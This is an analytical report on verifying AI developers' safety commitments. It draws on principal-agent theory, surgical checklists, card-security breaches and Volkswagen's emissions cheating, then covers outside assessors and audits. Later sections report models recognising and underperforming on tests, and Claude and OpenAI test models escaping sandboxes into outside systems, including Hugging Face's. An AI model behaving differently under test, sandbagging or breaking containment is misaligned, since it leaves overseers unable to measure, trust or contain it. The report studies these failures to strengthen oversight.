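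*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) modelled an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

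In a simple version of the model, a worker spends m hours on a measured task and u hours on an unmeasured one. The worker's personal cost, C(m + u), depends only on the total hours. The worker receives a fixed wage and perhaps a bonus, a, for each hour on the measured task. Most people don't dislike all work, so the model assumes that the worker will put in a certain number of hours even without a bonus and divide them as the employer asks.

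When only one task earns a bonus, an extra hour on the other task is just as tiring but earns nothing. The worker therefore moves every hour to the measured task, and keeps adding hours until the effort of another hour would outweigh the bonus. If the unmeasured task is essential, so that the employer gains nothing when no time is spent on it, the bonus eliminates the employer's entire benefit. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the employer should then pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

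For example, suppose an engineer is content to work 40 hours a week, has a personal cost of (hours − 40)²/2, and produces protection worth u × m, where u is unmeasured hours and m is measured hours. Without a bonus, the engineer splits the week evenly between the two, and the protection is worth 20 × 20 = 400. With a bonus of 5 per measured hour, the engineer works 45 hours, all of them measured, and the protection is worth 0 × 45 = 0.

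The result is less stark when one task makes the other easier. In a more general version, the best bonus is proportional to

B_m − B_u × (C_mu / C_uu)

where B_m and B_u are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, C_uu is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C_mu is how much harder work on one task makes work on the other. If C_mu is negative, the tasks support each other and the bonus should be larger. Keeping a log of exports, for instance, may help a security team notice a theft, so an auditor who insists on the log may also get better monitoring.

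A regulator is in a similar position to the employer, but uses fines and bad publicity instead of a bonus. When it prescribes a safeguard, it checks that the developer has the safeguard in place, but doesn't measure work such as reading approval requests properly or finding forgotten copies of the weights. Under an outcome standard, it measures whether the developer passes the test, which doesn't show whether the developer can stop attacks that the test leaves out. An outcome standard avoids the problem only if the test covers everything the regulator cares about.

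The model's conclusion that the bonus should be dropped is harder to apply to AI developers. It assumes the worker will do a fair amount unprompted. A developer that would spend little on safety without outside pressure might do neither the measured nor the unmeasured work if a regulator removed the requirement. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested giving the measured tasks to one worker and the unmeasured tasks to another. A developer can do something like this by separating its compliance staff from its security engineers, but a regulator has to deal with the company as a whole.

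### The surgical checklist

Hospitals count deaths, so researchers can check whether a prescribed list of safety measures reduces them. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, confirming details such as the patient's identity, the timing of antibiotics and the number of sponges.

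*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results at eight hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist. Ontario soon required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario* (2014), a study led by the surgeon David Urbach, made the same kind of comparison across the province. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) summarised the results and answered their critics.

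| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101 |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Source of complication figures | Trained data collectors and clinical teams | Administrative records |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

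Neither of the changes in Ontario was statistically significant, and no single hospital had a significant fall in deaths. Yet in the first half of 2013, nearly all of 97 large community hospitals reported 99 or 100 percent compliance, and the lowest reported figure was 91.6 percent.

One explanation is box-ticking. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial in which Lucian Leape argues that "gaming is universal" and that Ontario's surgical teams probably did not really use the checklist. A staff member, often an operating room nurse, recorded whether the team had completed it, and Leape thought that whoever had this job would make sure every box was ticked.

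Evidence from surgery makes this plausible. Gawande helped develop the surgical safety checklist and worked on its pilot study. He reports in *When checklists work and when they don't* that almost all British hospitals said they had adopted it, but observers found that staff followed its critical elements in only 9 percent of cases. In Colorado, hospitals said the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that its use was inconsistent. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) therefore had trained staff watch 854 operations instead of relying on the hospitals' reports.

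Gawande also argued that the Ontario study covered only the three months after adoption and was too small to detect a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the published figures partly supports him. The 95 percent range for the change in deaths runs from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 1 percent. The study could therefore have missed a worthwhile improvement, but its results are hard to reconcile with deaths falling by half.

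Urbach and his co-authors thought the pilot study had probably exaggerated the benefit. Its design could not fully separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes at the same hospitals. They pointed out that the checklist's steps could not halve deaths even in combination, and that many of them were already routine in North America. The pilot's figures give this some support. Deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent at its four hospitals in high-income countries, which could have been chance, and from 2.1 to 1.0 percent at the four in poorer countries.

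Besides the checklist, each pilot hospital had a local project leader, support from its administrators, training and a full-time data collector. Gawande said that Ontario's programme had no team training and did not track whether staff were using the checklist. Haynes and Gawande debated Urbach and Justin Dimick in *Is WHO’s surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Both sides cited South Carolina, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22 percent at hospitals that completed a full programme of coaching and team training, but there was no statewide effect. Haynes and Gawande attributed the fall to the careful introduction of the checklist. Urbach and Dimick replied that hospitals willing to finish such a programme differ from the rest in other ways.

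Even in the pilot, the steps that were easiest to record were a poor guide to results. Haynes and colleagues tracked six of them, and an auditor who scored hospitals on completing all six would have missed the fall in complications at two hospitals. At one, no patient received all six before or after the checklist was introduced, but the complication rate fell from 21.4 to 5.5 percent, and the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent. At the other, about 94 percent of patients received all six in both periods, yet the complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent.

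The case for distrusting self-reported compliance applies well to AI, but much of the rest of the comparison with surgery does not, because surgeons have no adversary looking for the step they skipped. AI regulators also have no equivalent of Ontario's death records. Even if every developer reported that two people had approved every export of its model weights, nobody could count thefts before and after the two-person rule to see whether it had helped.

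### Certified companies that thieves broke into

Card companies require shops and payment processors to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which consists mostly of named controls but allows alternatives to some of them. Assessors certify the larger businesses every year. Unlike surgeons, these businesses face people who look for gaps in their security.

Several certified companies have suffered large breaches:

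- Heartland, a payment processor, passed an audit in April 2008 and reported a breach in January 2009. According to Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009), it had fallen out of compliance at some point after the audit.
- Target told senators that an assessor had certified it on 20 September 2013. Thieves took data on up to 110 million of its customers that November and December, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014).
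- Hannaford, a supermarket chain, renewed its certificate in February 2008. Digital Transactions' *Hannaford Bros. Was in Compliance with PCI When Hacked* dates the breach to between 7 December and 10 March, so thieves were probably already stealing card numbers when the assessor approved the company.

Visa responded to such cases by saying that the companies had fallen out of compliance. The blogger Dissent (2009), in *Pointer*, quoted Visa's statement that, according to forensic reviews, no company had been in full compliance when it was breached. Jones and Chan (2015), in the Visa presentation *Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System*, similarly reported that most of the large American merchants that had suffered breaches had completed their validation beforehand, but that their systems no longer matched what the assessor had seen.

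This may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the standard works. After a breach, investigators search one company thoroughly, and most companies have something for them to find. Verizon, which regularly studies compliance with the standard, reported in 2015 that 80 percent of companies failed a check made between their annual assessments, according to Digital Transactions. Even if compliance gave no protection, investigators would therefore expect to find about four in five breached companies out of compliance. Compliance improved for a while, but Security Management's *Payment Problems* reports that full compliance then fell from 55.4 percent in 2016 to 27.9 percent in 2019.

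Critics of the standard often cite a figure with a similar problem. In 2010, Digital Transactions reported Verizon's finding that 21 percent of the breached organisations subject to the standard had passed their last annual assessment. If half of all comparable companies had passed, those that passed would have been breached at about a quarter of the rate of those that failed. If 21 percent of all comparable companies had passed, the two rates would have been the same. We therefore can't tell from the figure whether passing was associated with fewer breaches unless we also know the pass rate among companies that avoided a breach.

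Jones and Chan's examples of false security are more useful to a checker. They include a firewall whose rules allow all traffic and intrusion detection software that nobody has a process for using. A company with either could truthfully mark that safeguard as present on a checklist.

The comparison with model weights is fairly close, because card-handling shops and AI developers both rely on named controls against attackers who adapt. AI regulators could examine each company far more thoroughly, since they have only a handful of developers to inspect, compared with a vast number of shops. But the card industry learns that its certificates were wrong because stolen card numbers usually lead to fraud that banks notice, whereas someone who steals model weights can use them quietly for years.

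### Cars that recognised the test

Measuring results directly doesn't necessarily avoid these problems, because people can game the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests on a much larger scale.

The American limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was a precise outcome standard, and regulators could measure emissions cheaply by running cars on rollers in a laboratory through a set pattern of speeds. In September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that detected these tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and reduced them at other times. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times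 the legal limit. Nearly 500,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen later put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. The manufacturer had not anticipated this measurement, which required no access to the software.

An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by recognising testers' accounts, as Baker and colleagues warned. Outsiders can partly copy the road test by sending unannounced requests from ordinary accounts. This works for user-facing safeguards, although the developer may ban the testers, who may also need legal protection. It doesn't work for the security of model weights, because outsiders can't legally try to steal them without authorisation. Someone also has to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help an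 attacker, whereas a car's emissions can be physically measured.

### Houses that leaked after approval

New Zealand had a different problem with an outcome standard. Its building code of the early 1990s replaced many detailed rules with statements of what a building should achieve. One clause required "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside. Builders increasingly used plaster-like cladding with no drained gap behind it, often on houses with little roof overhang. From the late 1990s, many also built the frames from untreated timber, which rotted when water got in.

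Councils and private certifiers approved thousands of these houses. They could inspect drawings and a new wall, but they could not tell how the wall would perform after ten winters. In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. The government later moved partly back towards prescribed measures by again requiring treatment for most framing timber and by adding drained cavities behind riskier walls to its standard designs.

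Inspectors had no good test of the result when they had to decide, so nobody had to game one. The form of the code was only part of the cause, along with poor workmanship, architectural fashion and the change in timber. Those frames would still have rotted under a detailed rule that permitted untreated timber.

The comparison applies best to claims that safeguards are sufficient, which a regulator may have to accept or reject years before any failure appears. New Zealand eventually learned which designs failed from tens of thousands of damp houses. AI is harder in one respect, because a regulator concerned with catastrophes cannot wait for that kind of evidence. Unlike rain, attackers also search deliberately for weaknesses.

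### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their software to detect tests, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that this had become more common. Tests often look artificial, with tidy scenarios, invented company names or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. Some models' written reasoning includes statements that they are probably in a test.

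This can distort results even if the model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model complies with 5 percent of a certain kind of dangerous request in ordinary use but always refuses when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of the tests, testers will record a compliance rate of 1 percent, a fifth of the true figure.

More testing doesn't solve this. If a model recognised all of 3,000 failed attacks as tests, the upper bound of 0.1 percent calculated earlier would apply only to its behaviour in tests. More attempts of the same kind would make the figure look more precise, but it would still be misleading as an estimate of how the model behaves in real use.

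A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could also underperform on it and appear to be below the threshold in an if-then commitment, so the developer would never introduce the stronger safeguards. However, recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour, and a model that refuses dangerous requests everywhere will also refuse them in tests. Test recognition probably affects a separate classifier's results less than the model's own, because a classifier has a narrower task and does not follow instructions.

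For a checker, the main difference from the Volkswagen case is that the AI developer may also be deceived. An investigator who searches the company's emails and code may find no plan to cheat because there was none. Outsiders can make tests more like real use, or compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a sample of ordinary conversations. The comparison requires the developer's cooperation and protection for users' privacy. Neither method can prove that the model failed to recognise a test, because its output may not show that it did.

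### Letter and spirit at Anthropic

Developers' own staff also respond to what a policy rewards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky warns that when a safeguard seems unreasonable to the people who have to implement it, they may try hard to meet "its letter rather than its spirit." He calls this "goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He describes it as a general risk of rigid commitments and does not accuse particular colleagues of it. He also worries that work on a few prominent controls took effort away from routine security. That problem is closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since those staff were working sincerely on a real safeguard.

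Karnofsky also describes pressure on the judgement that triggers the safeguards. Anthropic's old policy would have required the company to pause or slow down alone if it found that a model had crossed either of two higher thresholds, one for weapons and one for AI research. He thought this could be extremely damaging to Anthropic and bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked these capabilities, or that the company's protections were on track to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

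This testimony is valuable because companies rarely admit to such pressure. But it also supports the policy rewrite that Karnofsky led, so readers can't assume it is neutral, and outsiders have no record of the discussions to check it against.

Developers have sometimes erred on the side of caution, as when Anthropic activated ASL-3 and OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High. In both cases, the company could add safeguards and still release the model. Crossing the thresholds that troubled Karnofsky would have meant stopping work. An outsider should therefore be more sceptical of a finding that a model is below a threshold when the opposite finding would have been more burdensome for the developer.

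A checker can look for signs of pressure without repeating the tests, using records such as when the developer fixed the threshold and the test, any later changes to either, who made the final decision, and written objections from staff. These records would not prove that the decision was right, but it would be a clear warning if the developer changed the threshold after the results came in.

Karnofsky's remedy was to separate risk assessments from their consequences. Anthropic's new risk reports describe how high the risk is, without having to show that the company has met a particular standard. He expects this to make honesty easier and thinks embarrassment will still motivate people. He recalls that colleagues considering a change to a safeguard often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update to their public report. But he concedes that the new policy does not force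 the company to write good reports. If a regulator later attaches penalties to what the reports contain, the old pressure is likely to return.

### A six-week delay

A developer can also meet the literal terms of a promise to wait without serving its purpose. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Suppose a developer announces that it has delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

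Such a delay might postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, perhaps by only a few days, because researchers can keep improving their methods while the large training run waits and use the improvements when it starts. Outsiders could not observe the effect directly, since they would have to compare events with what would have happened without the delay.

A delay to a stated month is a named measure, and in some ways an easy one to verify. An inspector with access to the data centres could use the kinds of power readings and computing records that Baker and colleagues discuss to check whether pretraining had begun before January. The inspector would also need a definition of pretraining, because without one a developer could run large "experiments" in December and transfer what it learned, or even a partly trained model, to the official run.

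Outsiders would find it harder to establish that the company had delayed anything. A January start is a six-week delay only if the company would otherwise have started in about mid-November. They would need planning documents from before the decision, such as chip reservations and staff schedules, to show that the run wasn't late anyway.

Even a genuine delay could be box-ticking if the company made little use of the time. The delay's stated purpose is to improve security and alignment, so its value doesn't depend only on how many days it postpones dangerous capabilities. Six weeks of good security work could matter a great deal even if it hardly slowed AI progress. A checker could ask which weaknesses the company planned to fix by January, how many it fixed, and whether it would postpone training again if the work was unfinished. Without a list of planned fixes, the company can meet the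 date even if its security is still weak.

Other promises to wait would raise similar difficulties. If a developer promised to pause the release of new models until its filters against misuse improved, anyone could see whether a new model had appeared, but outsiders would need a test and a pass mark for "improved" to judge whether the company had resumed too early. If it promised to wait two weeks before using each new model for research on AI capabilities, an auditor could check usage logs, provided the company had first defined what counts as a new model and as capabilities research.

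## Developer testing and outside assessors

The developers themselves judged most of the test results described so far. Anthropic decided which contestants in its public demonstration had found a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI's staff decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Both companies may have been right, but readers could not repeat the work to check.

### Why outcome claims rest on the developer

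The developer has access to the model, including versions that outsiders rarely see, such as one with its safeguards switched off or one still in training. It chooses the tests and the pass mark, knows which tests went badly, and usually decides what to publish.

Unpublished failures can make a weak safeguard look strong. Suppose a safeguard fails half of all serious red-team exercises. If a developer commissions four exercises, the safeguard has a 94 percent chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.5⁴), and the developer could publish only that result without saying anything false.

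This can happen even with an honest developer. The developer may have fixed a weakness after each failure, which would make the last result the most relevant. Readers still need to know about the earlier exercises, because a safeguard that passes on the fourth try may mainly stop the methods that earlier teams used to break it.

Developers do not always know what happened in their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each test. The fourth was in transcripts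 that the search had missed, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, so readers have to trust the model's judgement as well as the company's. Still, Anthropic might have missed the fourth incident if it had not been preparing records for an outsider.

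### What an assessor needs

An assessor needs access to the model and its logs. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release. Such tests can show how a model responds to outside users, but very little about how the developer's own staff use it or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved while working on the company's code.

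Assessors also need some freedom to choose what they examine. If the developer sets the question, the assessor's answer may be correct but still mislead readers. For example, a SOC 2 report can be clean but leave out the model weights. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers either give assessors any further information they ask for or tell them the specific reason for refusing.

An assessor with only a few days can find flaws but cannot say much about any they missed. A short assessment also ends before the assessor can check whether the developer's fixes worked.

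Finally, the assessor needs the right to publish. If a company blocks every unfavourable review, the public will see only favourable ones, however unsafe the company is. Assessors may have to leave out some secrets, but they can tell readers whether the omissions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR told readers that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

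### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's service. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the models had behaved.

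OpenAI had been running the models in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated from the outside world, but it did not contain them. An inspector with a list of named safeguards could still have confirmed that the sandbox existed. Charnock and colleagues attribute this and similar incidents to weaknesses in developers' monitoring and containment that no outsider had meaningfully examined beforehand. A requirement that applies only to released models would also not cover internal testing, when the harm occurred.

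By late August, OpenAI had published its own technical report. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credited the company with some good practical steps but thought it had left the most important questions mostly unanswered. He saw little reflection on OpenAI's decisions or safety culture, and found METR's account far more revealing. This is only one commentator's view, but a company that investigates itself has a reason to write more about its repairs than about who made which decision.

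The outside investigation had serious gaps too. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their findings are therefore better evidence of the problems they identified than of how many others they may have missed.

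### Compliance reviews

Researchers have proposed several ways to give outsiders regular access. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which an independent party checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The paper treats the adequacy of the framework as a matter for a separate review.

Vague promises make it difficult for the reviewer to form a view just by reading the framework. The reviewer could instead turn the framework into a list of controls and check each one. For a promise to protect model weights, the list might include two-party authorization for every export. The reviewer could also turn the framework into a list of processes and judge how mature each one is, for instance by asking how the company decides who may approve exports and how it corrects mistakes.

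Either translation gives the reviewer a lot of influence. A reviewer who turns "appropriate controls" into twelve specific items has largely written the requirement, and has replaced an outcome standard with prescribed safeguards. A company could meet all twelve and still disagree with its critics about whether its controls were appropriate.

Homewood and colleagues describe a "minimalist" and a "comprehensive" version of the review. A company could truthfully announce either as a "third-party compliance review." In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm looks at documents about how the company intends to govern itself, and the public learns only that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, accountants and subject experts also examine technical systems and interview staff. They repeat the review every year, the company publishes a summary, and it delays certain actions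 until it complies in key areas.

These reviews may also improve compliance. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management. Other staff may censor themselves when a reviewer is present.

### Audits with levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposed a broader check. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They could set their own criteria instead of only confirming that the company had applied its chosen ones. Such an audit covers compliance, and it can cover sufficiency if the auditors set their own criteria. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations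 that assess AI companies, so they know the work well but also have an interest in demand for it growing.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's findings. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4.

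Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They made level 2 a near-term goal for the leading companies and said that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. The levels describe the quality of the audit, so a level 2 audit might show convincingly that a company's security is poor.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it. They therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

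### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works within the developer, usually in its offices, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the assessment found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

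In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting assessors on a continuing basis, and Sam Altman of OpenAI later promised independent evaluators similar access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

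Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded assessors examine whether monitoring reliably flags harmful behaviour, whether AI agents can get around the restrictions on them, and whether current ways of keeping models aligned are likely to keep working. These questions all concern whether the safeguards are sufficient. Amodei also wanted the assessors to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, which is a compliance check. The same team could do both, but it would have to divide its time.

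| | Compliance review | Frontier AI audit | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the company follow its own framework? | Are its claims true, and do its practices meet policy, law and good practice? | Do its internal controls work? |
| Access | From governance documents to technical systems, depending on the version | Confidential information, with more at higher levels | Similar to an employee's |
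| Timing | Once, yearly or after an event | Periodic reviews with continuous monitoring | Ideally continuous |
| Publication | From a bare acknowledgement to a detailed report | A standard report stating the level of assurance | Ideally a detailed report at least every quarter |
| What it checks | Compliance | Both | Mainly sufficiency, with compliance if the terms include it |

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

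Anthropic's 2026 policy introduced Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the risk from its models and explains its reasoning. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company now rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

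The same report disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its filters against biological weapons misuse. Outsiders would have had great difficulty finding this gap in the coverage of a named safeguard. The disclosure lends some support to Karnofsky's hope that the new format would encourage honesty, though readers don't know what else the company considered including.

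Anthropic's argument about misalignment resembles a safety case and has eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that the misalignment it knows about would probably cause little harm, and that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. If it is wrong about this unknown misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken the evidence for more than one claim at once.

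### METR's October review

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that METR's embedded team later received, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but changed no conclusions.

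METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. METR gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to keep the models aligned, so its agreement with Anthropic doesn't mean it found the safeguards sufficient. The case for low risk will get weaker as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. An invented example illustrates why this is a serious criticism. Suppose a company's methods produce the answer "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low, and 60 percent of the time when it is high. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should move only from 50 to about 61 percent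 confidence that the risk is low:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But readers of only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring, and could not have known this without the review.

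METR (2026) had earlier reached a similarly divided verdict on the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It said that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

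In both reviews, the developer's conclusion was correct but its argument was inadequate. A regulator would miss this if it asked the assessor only whether the conclusion was right. It should also ask whether the developer's methods would have detected a problem if there had been one, because the developer will probably use them again on its next model.

### What deeper access changed

METR had much more information by November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by that date. Failing to detect such a crossing would delay any protections tied to the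 threshold.

METR published a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

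Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers were quite uncertain how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they cannot see it. The October reviewers had far less information but published their review without redactions. When an assessor sees more, readers may have to take more of its findings on trust, so they need to know a lot about the assessor's competence and independence.

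### The White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four commitments included working with independent external auditors or evaluators, but it set no dates. The White House published a set of deadlines in December, after its AI task force met with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

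| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could find out |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company has named such a team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether an auditor has a contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the company has announced them, and how detailed they are |
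| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying | Whether the company reports a meeting |

A journalist could check by New Year's Day whether each company had named an auditor, but this wouldn't show whether the company's controls worked. The deadlines don't specify what the auditor must examine or when it must finish. Since the pledges are voluntary, a company could also miss a deadline without breaking any law.

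The order of the deadlines creates another problem. Companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for their controls, and they write those standards themselves. An auditor could help a company write good standards, but would then be judging its own advice. If the auditor stays out of the drafting, it may have to audit the company against weak standards.

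The accord also does not define independence, so a firm could count as an independent auditor even if it earns most of its income from the developer or its staff own the developer's shares. Anthropic has stricter criteria of its own, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The accord does not require the other signatories to adopt similar criteria.

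### State audit laws

An Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the section that contains their main duties. One of those duties is to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations of catastrophic risks."

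The yearly audit checks compliance, while the law addresses whether safeguards are sufficient through the framework, in which the developer must describe its approach to having outsiders assess their effectiveness. A developer with a modest approach could describe it accurately and pass that part of the audit. The auditor would have more to check if the framework named the assessor, the systems it would examine and the date of its report.

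New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, relies mainly on requiring developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees these duties. Like California's SB 53, the act gives officials information they can follow up, but how much is independently checked depends on how the office uses its powers.

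The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI more directly requires evidence about outcomes. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry out model evaluations. An outside test of a model can produce evidence about whether safeguards are sufficient, which an audit of documents cannot. Such a test still has the limits of any red-team exercise, and testing the model alone would not have examined the containment that failed at OpenAI.

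### Confidentiality and cost

Developers worry that assessors will leak secrets or create new security weaknesses. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a configuration mistake during a compliance review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One.

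Companies can already reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open, restricting each person to certain systems and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site allows stronger physical controls than remote access does. Brundage and colleagues add that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers. These precautions make it safer to show an assessor the evidence, but readers still can't see what the company redacts.

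Reviews also cost money and take time from senior staff, engineers and lawyers. Some of the expense and work is about the same for small and large companies. In the very small teams that Painter described, a review that occupied five people could stop other important work. Standard contracts and one staff member to handle requests would help. A smaller company could also start with a narrower review, provided it said clearly what the reviewer had left out.

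### Who can judge the judges

Many auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit, and may fear losing a client if they are too strict. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

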